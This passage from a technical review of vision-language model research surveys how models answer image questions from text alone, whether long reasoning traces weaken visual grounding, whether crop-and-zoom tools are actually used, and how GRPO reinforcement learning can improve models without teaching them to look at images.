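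The comparison was uneven because only the text-only model had trained on the benchmark's questions. The blind network of 2015 had the same advantage over people who guessed without the images. The result is therefore weak evidence about the radiologists' skill or how the other models reached their answers. But it does show that a model can learn enough from the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options to outscore experts who look at the X-rays.

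Models that had no such training also do well on ReXVQA without images. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 of its four-option questions. The models averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them, a corrected ratio of about 0.73.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Every model in the comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove each question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. Optionally, they also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any remaining questions it answers correctly.

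Using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and without its optional step, B-Clean removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 67.1%, down from 76.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The models probably answered many of the removed questions correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them, and each added model would raise that share. Ahmed and colleagues applied B-Clean's rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions. Random guessing by five models would have flagged 70%. The actual figure was lower partly because the models sometimes declined to answer, and GPT-5.5 returned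 an empty response to 79% of all the questions it received without images. The share of questions that B-Clean removes is therefore a poor measure of how many can be answered from the text alone.

The filter also biases the remaining questions, because it keeps only those that every model answered wrongly from the text alone, much as VQA-CP made the common training answers wrong in the test. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with images, about what random guessing would give. They may be bad at reading microscope images, but a model that sensibly combined the image with its prior would also do badly on questions selected because the prior was wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, not as an absolute measure of vision.

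### Benchmarks that still need the images

Without images, the newest models score close to chance when the answer is hard to guess from the question. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two options. Without the images, every model scored between 49% and 60%, where chance is 50%. With them, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Gemini's chance-corrected blind retention, the share of its above-chance accuracy that remains without images, is therefore at most 0.23, although the uncorrected ratio could be as high as 0.64.

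The images also helped the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested much more on some benchmarks than on others. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, average accuracy rose from 12% without the images to 89% with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it rose only from 41% to 43%. The researchers limited most of the models to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so the gain on MedXpertQA-MM might have been larger with longer reasoning. GPT-5.1, with extended thinking, gained about 22 points from the images on that benchmark.

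## What longer reasoning does to perception

A vision-language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) of its reasoning trace from a distribution that depends on everything before it:

p(next token | image, question, trace so far)

As a model reasons, its trace grows while the image and question stay the same. Many researchers suspect that long reasoning weakens visual grounding, because an early misreading or plausible guess becomes part of the model's input and can outweigh the image.

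The clear photograph of a banana described earlier favoured green over yellow by 100 to 9. Suppose the trace already contains the line "the banana is yellow", and the model treats this line as 20 times as likely if the banana is yellow as if it is green. The odds become 100 to 180, and the model answers "yellow". The line adds no new evidence because it came from the same prior and photograph, so the model has counted its prior twice. A line that correctly recorded a green skin would instead raise the odds of green.

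### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for all eight. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. On five benchmarks that mainly test perception, the reasoning models hallucinated (described things the images did not show) more than the base model. The researchers also grouped the models by training method. The base model did best, followed by models trained only by reinforcement learning, then models that had first learned from written examples of reasoning (supervised training).

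The ranking of the two training methods depends on only a few models. On RH-Bench, Liu and colleagues' own test, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 62.0% on perception questions, and the two trained with both stages averaged 57.5%. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one trained with both stages (50.6%) scored between the other two (48.7% and 52.8%). The models also differed in their training data. The researchers did not retrain any of them, and they describe their conclusions about training data as observational.

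They also varied the length of the trace within the same model, which is a better test of length itself. They did this in three ways:

- Budget forcing sets a limit on the number of reasoning tokens.
- Test-time scaling stops the model partway and adds the word "Wait", so that it continues.
- Latent state steering changes the model's internal activations. The researchers averaged the activations over long traces and subtracted the average over short ones. This gave a direction d for each layer, and they added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

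steered state = original state + α·d

A positive α makes the trace longer and a negative one makes it shorter. As traces got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking earlier on perception questions than on mathematics. The traces were short by current standards, with at most about 300 tokens on perception questions and 600 on reasoning questions. A model trained to reason also lost accuracy on both kinds of question when its trace was left empty.

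### Measuring the trade-off

Since perception and reasoning peak at different lengths, a comparison at one length can mislead. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced RH-AUC, the area under a curve of perception against reasoning. They measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H at several trace lengths, rescale each so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and sort the results by R. The area is then

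RH-AUC = Σ ½ · (R(i+1) − R(i)) · (H(i+1) + H(i))

Suppose a model scores 40%, 48% and 50% on reasoning and 60%, 62% and 56% on perception at three reasoning lengths. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 1 for reasoning and 0.67, 1 and 0 for perception, and the area under the curve of perception against reasoning is 0.77. If perception instead fell in a straight line as reasoning improved, the area would be 0.5.

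The rescaling seems to apply to each model separately, which hides how large the changes are. A model whose perception accuracy falls from 63% to 61% can get the same RH-AUC as one whose accuracy falls from 63% to 40%. In the published scores, ThinkLite-VL-7B got 63.3% of the perception questions and 50.4% of the reasoning questions right, and its RH-AUC is 0.52. Ocean-R1-3B did worse on both (52.8% and 45.6%), yet its RH-AUC is 0.53. RH-AUC describes the shape of the trade-off, so it is of little use without the accuracies.

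### Spatial questions and a grey image

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested seventeen models on thirteen benchmarks of spatial questions, such as where one object is relative to another. Prompting models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by about 3% on average. Seven of the eight reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself did when it answered directly.

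The table shows average accuracy with and without reasoning. The last column shows how often each model, when reasoning, chose the option "Cannot determine from the image" in No-Image++, a test that replaces the real image with a plain grey one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct answer | Chose "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 59.7 | 62.7 | 43.4 |
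| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 25.3 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 62.7 | 36.0 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 62.6 | 11.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 62.2 | 47.7 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 62.5 | 31.0 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 47.8 | 11.2 |

Saying that seven of the eight models fell short of the base model without reasoning overstates the result, since ThinkLite and GThinker did so by less than 0.2 points. When the base model also had to reason, six of the eight beat it. Training had improved their reasoning about images, but mostly just enough to match the base model's score without reasoning.

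The direct answers help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Five of the reasoning models came within about half a point of the base model when they answered directly, so training had apparently left their perception intact. For three of those five, reasoning lowered the score by one to two points. Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision scored below the base model with or without reasoning, which suggests that their training was responsible. Vision-R1 was first trained on 200,000 written examples of reasoning, compared with 7,000 for GThinker and about 20,000 for ViGoRL. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that supervised training does the most damage. GThinker's low score for direct answers reflects a formatting failure, because it often wrote blank lines until it ran out of tokens.

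On No-Image++, the base model chose "cannot determine" 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it reasoned. The weights were the same in both cases, so the request to reason must have caused the drop. Four of the reasoning models chose the option less than 12% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for random choice. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL gave coordinates for a cave entrance in the grey image and concluded that the cave was below the trees.

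Some of these models may have avoided the option for reasons unrelated to long traces. ViGoRL is prompted to select the most relevant option if the correct answer is unclear. Models trained only on answerable questions may also learn to always give an answer, which is how Ahmed and colleagues explained why models describe missing images. The comparison of the base model with itself is therefore the best evidence here, though it concerns only a missing image.

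Kancheti and colleagues also tested models with the grey image but without the extra option. Random guessing would score 38.8%, and the base model scored 38.6%. Vision-G1, the only reasoning model to beat the base model on the real images, scored 44.5%. Its chance-corrected blind retention is 0.23, while the base model's is about zero. Some of Vision-G1's small advantage on the real images may therefore come from the text of the questions.

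### Larger models and other tasks

The loss was small or absent in the five OpenAI models that Kancheti and colleagues tested. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-5's score by 0.65 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.23, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o gained half a point or less. They suggest that concise reasoning traces avoid the loss. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600, including many phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider".

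Length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost only 0.64 points despite its long traces. The GPT-5 models also reason in hidden text before they write a visible answer, so the 350 visible characters may be only part of GPT-5-mini's reasoning. A prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning may not turn off the hidden reasoning.

The effect also depends on the task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, tested 22 models on twelve kinds of task. In models without special training in reasoning, answering step by step lowered performance by 4.6% on locating objects, 4.8% on counting them and 3.3% on questions that need outside knowledge. It raised performance by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models tended to improve and smaller ones tended to get worse.

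*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) suggests why some perception tasks benefit from longer reasoning. It tested models on pictures of objects built from coloured blocks. For twelve open models, a reasoning mode with task-specific instructions raised accuracy at counting an object's different colours by 13.9 points. A model can write down each colour as it finds it and then count the list. But accuracy at giving the exact number of blocks of every colour rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%, compared with 93.3% for people, and models often repeated a misreading throughout the reasoning trace.

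A further experiment showed that putting visual evidence into words can help a lot. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to count the blocks of each colour, then asked it which colours were most common. It was right 35.0% of the time from the images alone and 74.2% when it also received its own counts as text. When those counts were exactly right, adding them raised accuracy from 40.8% to 99.4%. A trace can therefore improve an answer about an image, provided that what the model writes down is correct.

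Other studies found clear gains from reasoning in commercial models:

- In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), models looked for a target among up to 32 items. With the largest displays, a mid-tier model was right 98% of the time with thinking and 90% without it.
- *PerceptionComp* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions about complex videos correctly each time its thinking budget doubled, from 1,024 tokens up to 8,192.
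- In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning and 92 with low reasoning effort. The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at any setting.

The full title of the maze study states that high accuracy "does not imply visual planning". A model might copy the maze into text once and then search the text, so the task would test its reading of the image only at the start.

### Attention, and a rival explanation

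Liu and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to weaker attention to the image. The reasoning model they examined attended less to the image than its base model did, and even less when they lengthened its reasoning trace. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models attended less to images than their base models did.

Some of the decline in attention to the image as the trace gets longer is arithmetic. Attention weights add up to one, so every token the model writes competes with the image for a share. If an image takes up 700 tokens and the prompt 100, evenly spread attention gives the image 87.5%. After a trace of 1,200 tokens, the image's share is 35%, even though the model treats each image token no differently from any other. By then, the model may also have written down everything it needs from the image, much as someone solving a geometry problem would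 look at the diagram first and calculate later. This could also explain why Jin and colleagues found fewer phrases such as "let me double-check the image" towards the end of the trace.

Attention weights alone do not show what caused an answer. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a model that fills in its answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. The model attended to the image nearly as much for hallucinated words as for words that matched the image. Changing the attention is a better test of cause. In *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025), increasing attention to the image reduced hallucination, as it did for Veikherman and colleagues. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) instead blames excess attention to the system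 prompt, at the expense of both the image and the question. A successful intervention shows that more attention to the image can help, but not that a decline in attention to the image over a long trace caused the errors.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, object that attention to the image also declines in older models that write no reasoning trace. They looked for a cause specific to reasoning, mainly in R1-Onevision-7B. They used GPT-5 to divide that model's traces into normal steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model reasons by association and might, for example, go from a beach to a surfboard that isn't there. Three people checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

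Hallucinations in the trace and in the answer were also closely correlated (above 0.96). Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that errors spread from one to the other, which is likely, but a misread image could also cause both. The fivefold difference is partly to be expected, because an associative step almost by definition goes beyond what the image shows.

Their remedy provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the labels. For each candidate word, they calculate how strongly each of the m image positions suggests that word, and measure how evenly this support is spread:

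E = −Σ p(i) · log p(i) / log m

The visual entropy, E, measures how widely a word's support is spread across positions in the image. It is 0 if all the support comes from one position and 1 if the support is spread evenly over the whole image. When E exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies each word's probability by e^(−αE), with α between 0 and 1, which favors words tied to a particular place in the image. In the 3-billion-parameter model GRIT, this lowered a standard measure of invented objects in image descriptions from 23.8 to 16.0.

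Divergent thinking and trace length may both matter, since a longer trace leaves more room for associations. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that models rely more on language priors just after words such as "however" and "wait". If so, when a trace is lengthened by adding "Wait", as in one of Liu and colleagues' three methods, the word itself might cause errors as well as the extra length.

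### Returning to the image

Several remedies direct the model back to the image while it reasons. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes one called TVC, which reintroduces the image at important stages of the trace and drops redundant image tokens. *Remember-R1* (2026) criticizes supplying the image again for adding computation at inference, and instead uses reinforcement learning to reduce the forgetting.

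Generating new images during reasoning does not reliably help either. *See2Think* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reasoning directly from the original image worked best for geometry and other flat diagrams, and no strategy had a clear advantage in real-world scenes.

Another remedy ties each reasoning step to a place in the image. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 24,022 examples for this purpose. To find the colour of a plate, for instance, the model gives coordinates for a man, then for the woman beside him, then for the plate in her hand. Training on these examples made models' answers agree better with the regions they pointed to.

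Before this training, models' answers and locations agreed poorly, and larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.1% of the test questions correctly and scored 56.8% for consistency between answer and location. The 72-billion-parameter version answered 74.8% correctly but scored 39.0% for consistency. Some of the inconsistency may reflect difficulty in writing coordinates, since the smallest model tested answered 64.0% of the questions correctly but located nothing. Coordinates also don't prove that a model used the image. ViGoRL was trained to attach coordinates to its reasoning steps, and when shown a grey rectangle, it gave coordinates for a cave.

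### Zooming and cropping

Many recent models can crop and enlarge part of an image while they reason, to see details that the first view may have lost. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models actually use the crops. They compared answers with and without the tool, then replaced every crop with a random part of the same image. The table shows accuracy on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs.

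| Model | No tool | Tool | Tool with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

DeepEyes was no more accurate with the tool than without it, and wrong crops did not lower its accuracy. The three models at the bottom of the table gained more from the tool, and their accuracy collapsed with random crops. Part of this collapse came from the limit on tool calls. These models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept trying until they reached the limit, as Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of cases. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. The models' responses clearly depended on the crops, even if the models handled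 bad ones poorly.

To measure the value of a single crop, Wang and colleagues used the gap between the probability of the right option and that of the strongest wrong one. They compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random crop that followed the same tool call:

visual evidence gain = gap after real crop − gap after random crop

For DeepEyes, a real crop widened the gap by 0.412 on average and a random crop widened it by 0.359, so most of the change did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average increase was 0.200 with a real crop and 0.001 with a random one.

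The researchers classified Qwen3-VL-8B as "calling without looking" on 70.7% of the V* questions. Only 20.9% were "calibrated", meaning that a crop helped and the model then stopped in time, and these accounted for essentially all of the tool's benefit. Both results depend partly on how the categories are defined. "Calling without looking" includes every case in which the model already strongly favoured the right answer before its first crop. The crop may be unnecessary in those cases, but the model might still use one that contradicted its answer. The calibrated group contains only questions on which at least one crop favoured the right answer, so a gain there is expected.

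In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the crops during training as well. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use with real crops. For another copy, they kept the same crop requests but replaced each crop with a line of text reporting that the image had been skipped. The copy trained without crops scored 1.4 points higher on average across six benchmarks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes to make it, such as the coordinates and a prediction of what is there.

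The experiment can't show where the benefit comes from in a model that gains from its tools, as Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did, because neither kind of training improved on the original model's direct answers. The original model averaged 73.9% on these benchmarks when it answered directly, compared with 69.8% after training with crops and 71.2% after training without them. According to Shao and colleagues, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) traced over 70% of the gains from training with crop-and-zoom tools to general improvement in the model and the rest to the tool.

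Wang and colleagues could not test closed models in this way, but other evidence suggests that tools help the strongest ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 questions that are hard to answer from a single description of the image, such as following one rope through a tangle. Without tools, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%. More reasoning effort did little to close the gap. Three coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They gained most where such programs work reliably, and on realistic images they often failed to notice when a program had gone wrong.

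## Reinforcement learning on image questions, and whether its reward requires looking

Most of the open reasoning models discussed so far learned partly from rewards for correct answers. Whether this training improves a model's use of images depends on how often the model needs the image to answer correctly, because the reward also reinforces correct answers based on the text alone.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

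A widely used algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares the reward for each with the average for the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model samples five answers to a question, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.22. Training then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

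Most versions also limit how far the model can move. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, maximise the following quantity, averaged over the words of all the answers:

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)·A) − β·KL

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is a word's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range, so changing a word's probability beyond that range in one update doesn't increase the objective. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

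Nothing in these formulas refers to the image. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly from the text alone, 91% of groups will contain both right and wrong answers, close to the maximum of 94% at a 50% chance. The model then gets a learning signal from nearly every question without using the image. The reward reinforces whatever the right answers had in common, which might be a correct calculation, a tidy format or a lucky guess.

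The banana example shows how reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised training. Suppose 90 bananas are yellow and 10 are green, and a model ignores the photographs, answering "yellow" with probability p and "green" otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, which is highest when the model always answers "yellow". Supervised training minimizes log loss, which is lowest at p = 0.9. Rewarding correct answers therefore makes the model's prior more extreme than the frequencies in the data, unless the KL penalty prevents it.

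Sharpening also removes the examples that could correct it. If the model answers "yellow" 99% of the time, a group of five answers about a green banana contains a "green" only 4.9% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal. Supervised training would give the same model a loss of 6.6 bits on every green banana. GRPO can still correct the model if it uses the photograph at least a little. The model will then answer "green" more often for green bananas, and training will reinforce the difference.

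### Training on grey rectangles

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of this training depends on images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. One version received the real diagrams, one received captions written by the untrained model, one received no images and one received plain grey canvases. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on 601 test questions.

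| Training input | Tested with real images | Tested with grey canvases | Tested with no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Real images | 41.3 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Captions | 34.6 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| No images | 31.2 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Grey canvases | 29.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

Training on grey canvases produced 52% of the gain from training on real images. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, it produced 78% (95% interval 64% to 92%), but this figure comes from a single pair of runs. Ye and colleagues call these improvements "blind gains".

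Half of the improvement at 3 billion parameters, and more than half at 7 billion, needed no diagrams in training. These blind gains almost disappeared when the images were removed at test, so the models still depended heavily on the diagrams to answer. That dependence could be mistaken for evidence that training had taught them to read diagrams. Removing the images during training shows whether the models learned from them, and follows the same logic as the experiments with random cues that exposed the debiasing methods of 2019.

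A model can get better at geometry problems with diagrams without training on any diagrams, because solving them also requires choosing a theorem, calculating and stating an answer. The model can practise all of these on problems whose text contains enough information. Better formatting explains some of the gain, since the checker could not extract an answer from the untrained model's response to 104 of the 601 questions. But on the other 497, training on grey canvases still recovered 51% of the gain.

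Two further tests separated reading a value from finding where to read it. In the first, an arrow marked a point on a plot and the model had to give the point's coordinate. In the second, the point was named but not marked, so the model also had to locate it. Both tests measured pair accuracy, the share of image pairs for which a model answers correctly about both images. On marked points, the 3-billion-parameter model started at 32.0% and gained 14.3 points after training on real diagrams, compared with 13.8 after training on grey canvases. On named points, it started at 45.5% and lost 2.8 points after training on grey canvases. Training on real diagrams added only 1.8 points, so it barely improved the model's ability to locate a point.

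Only the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed any sign of learning to locate points from the diagrams, and the effect was small. Training on real diagrams raised its accuracy on named points by 3.5 percentage points, while training on grey canvases raised it by 1.2, which could be chance.

### Longer training and the loss of grounding

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with real diagrams. The table shows its accuracy on Geometry3K and its pair accuracy on named points in two runs.

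| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

By the end of training, the model was far better at geometry problems than before but worse at locating a named point. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. The loss is fairly small, 4.8 and 4.2 points in the two runs, but both 95% intervals exclude zero.

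The cause of the decline in grounding is unclear. Besides lasting longer, these runs differed from the shorter ones by updating the vision encoder, using an unfiltered set of questions and adding a reward for correct formatting. Accuracy on Geometry3K also peaked at step 200, when grounding was still within a point of its starting value. Both then declined, so the cause may be ordinary overtraining rather than a direct tradeoff between accuracy and grounding.

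In the 100-step experiment, each of the three runs with grey canvases failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved. All three failed on the same 39 of these pairs, far more than chance would produce, and nearly always gave the same wrong answers. The most common was "1" where the right answer was "−1". Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the training images did not cause them. The untrained model probably already tended to drop minus signs, and training strengthened that tendency, which would be a case of the sharpening described above.

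### Which parts of the model change

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, looked for changes common to three families of models. Each family had a base model, a version with supervised training on reasoning, and a final version with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on four mathematics and logic benchmarks rose at every stage. To find out why, the researchers scored three abilities separately:

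- Vision is the share of general image questions that a model answers correctly with the image but not with a black rectangle in its place.
- Vision-to-reasoning alignment is the share of mathematics questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.
- Reasoning is accuracy on mathematics questions that have no image.

Neither vision nor reasoning improved steadily from stage to stage. However, the vision score is flawed because it counts only questions that the model can answer with the image but not without it. The score therefore falls when a model gets better at guessing without the image, even if it sees as well as before.

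To locate these abilities, Li and colleagues swapped the visual tokens of two nearly identical images, one layer at a time, and noted which swaps changed the answer. They also skipped single layers while a model solved written mathematics problems. Simple recognition depended mostly on the first third of the layers. Counting and reading text also needed the middle third, and mathematics depended mostly on the last third.

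Reinforcement learning mostly changed the middle and late layers. Copying these layers into the supervised version mainly improved reasoning and alignment. Freezing the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the gain, whereas freezing the early layers mattered much less. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change mainly how a model uses visual information after the early layers have processed it. This could still correct many errors, because a model's visual tokens often contain the evidence for the right answer even when it answers wrongly, as Veikherman and colleagues found.

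Li and colleagues also found that models attended more to the image while reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. This could be consistent with the finding that reasoning models attend less to images than their base models do, because the comparisons use different baselines. Supervised training might reduce attention to the image and reinforcement learning might then restore part of it, which would also fit the evidence that supervised training harms perception more.

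### Misleading text

If training strengthens a model's tendency to follow text, false text should mislead it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They asked the models simple questions about counting and spatial relations. In one condition, a caption before the question strongly suggested a wrong answer. In another, the researchers wrote a wrong opening for the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue it.

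Both reduced accuracy substantially. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers added a disclaimer to the caption ("But I might be wrong") or the words "But I think" to the planted reasoning. Commercial models had the same weakness but were much more robust.

Some loss of accuracy from a false caption is reasonable, since a caption is normally evidence about a picture and there is no reason to expect it to be false. A planted line of reasoning differs from a caption because the model treats it as its own earlier work. By Bayes' rule, a clear photograph should outweigh either.

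Some models answered correctly despite the misleading reasoning that had been planted, but often only by contradicting their own trace. Another language model judged whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer. The models that best resisted the planted reasoning had the most mismatches, even when nothing had been planted. Their answers evidently did not depend entirely on the trace. This helped accuracy here, but it makes the trace a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

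Zhao and colleagues also measured how certain each model was of its answer after it wrote its reasoning. On 3DSRBench, a benchmark of spatial questions, Vision-R1 was right 54% of the time, but the entropy of its answers was only 0.00002, so it was almost completely certain even when it was wrong. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the entropy rose to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed, so the reasoning seems to have mainly made Vision-R1 more confident. The entropy of SpaceR's answers, by contrast, was high throughout.

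In one set of training experiments, reinforcement learning raised benchmark accuracy but could also make the reasoning traces less consistent with the answers and the model less robust to changes in the accompanying text. Adding examples with true and false captions to the training data made the model more robust, but the traces still became less consistent with the answers.

### Questions that can't be answered without looking

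Ye and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the training questions, leaving GRPO and the reward as they were. They wanted the questions to have a property they call visual resolvability, which means that the model needs the image to answer correctly and that it succeeds on some attempts but not all. The second condition is there so that each group of answers contains both right and wrong answers.

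They measured both by sampling 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without it:

visual necessity = success rate with the image − success rate without it

learnability: 0 < success rate with the image < 1

The questions concern computer-generated plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. One type asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, without naming the point. In one plot, the lowest point is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In its counterfactual partner, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and the answer is 6. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the image changes in a way that doesn't affect the answer. A second type of question asks only for the label of the lowest point. Of the 2,880 questions, 93% met both conditions. Without the images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly only 0.3% of the time.

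The formula for mixed groups gives only about 1.5% mixed groups at a success rate of 0.3%. In the runs, 2% to 5% of the groups for coordinate questions were mixed at the first step with grey canvases, compared with 58% to 67% with real images. The 0.3% success rate is unusually low because the model's default answer without an image was 0, which was never correct. Guessing evenly among the 14 possible coordinates would be right about 7% of the time, and 30% of groups would then be mixed. The scenes leave little room for learning without the image, but the low rate of mixed groups was partly due to the model's poor default answer.

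The main test used new plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. Accuracy at finding the described point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps. The researchers ran the controls for only 30 steps, so the table compares all versions at step 30. It shows averages of three or four runs, tested with images and no captions. The last column gives pair accuracy on a separate set of plots that the researchers made before the training data.

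| Training for 30 steps | Finding a described point | Locating a named point |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.5 | 76.8 |
| Real images | 74.6 | 91.3 |
| Real images, with coordinate questions that name the point | 70.7 | 92.8 |
| Real images plus captions | 54.5 | 81.1 |
| Grey canvases | 39.3 | 77.2 |

Training on grey canvases produced at least half of the gain on Geometry3K, but it produced no gain here. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from the images, at least for the first 30 steps. On its own, though, this control is limited, because the model trained on grey canvases earned almost no reward for correctness and so had little to learn from.

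Training with captions addresses this objection. A larger model had described each training image without knowing the question, and its captions often contained the answer. From the captions alone, the untrained model could answer 58% of the questions about 8 points and 45% of those about 12. Training earned nearly the maximum reward by step 30 with or without captions, but with them the gain on new images was 12 percentage points instead of 32. The model learned much less about using the images, even though the images and the reward were the same. It still learned something from them, perhaps because the captions were often incomplete.

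Naming the point in the coordinate questions made little difference. A model that learned separately to identify the lowest point and to read the coordinates of a named point could mostly combine the two skills. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular wording, as long as the model needs the image to earn the reward.

The vision encoder was frozen throughout training, so a given image produced the same visual input to the language model before and after. That input must already have contained the information, and the language model learned to use it. This fits the results of Li and colleagues and is direct evidence that training can teach a model to use information it had encoded but not used.

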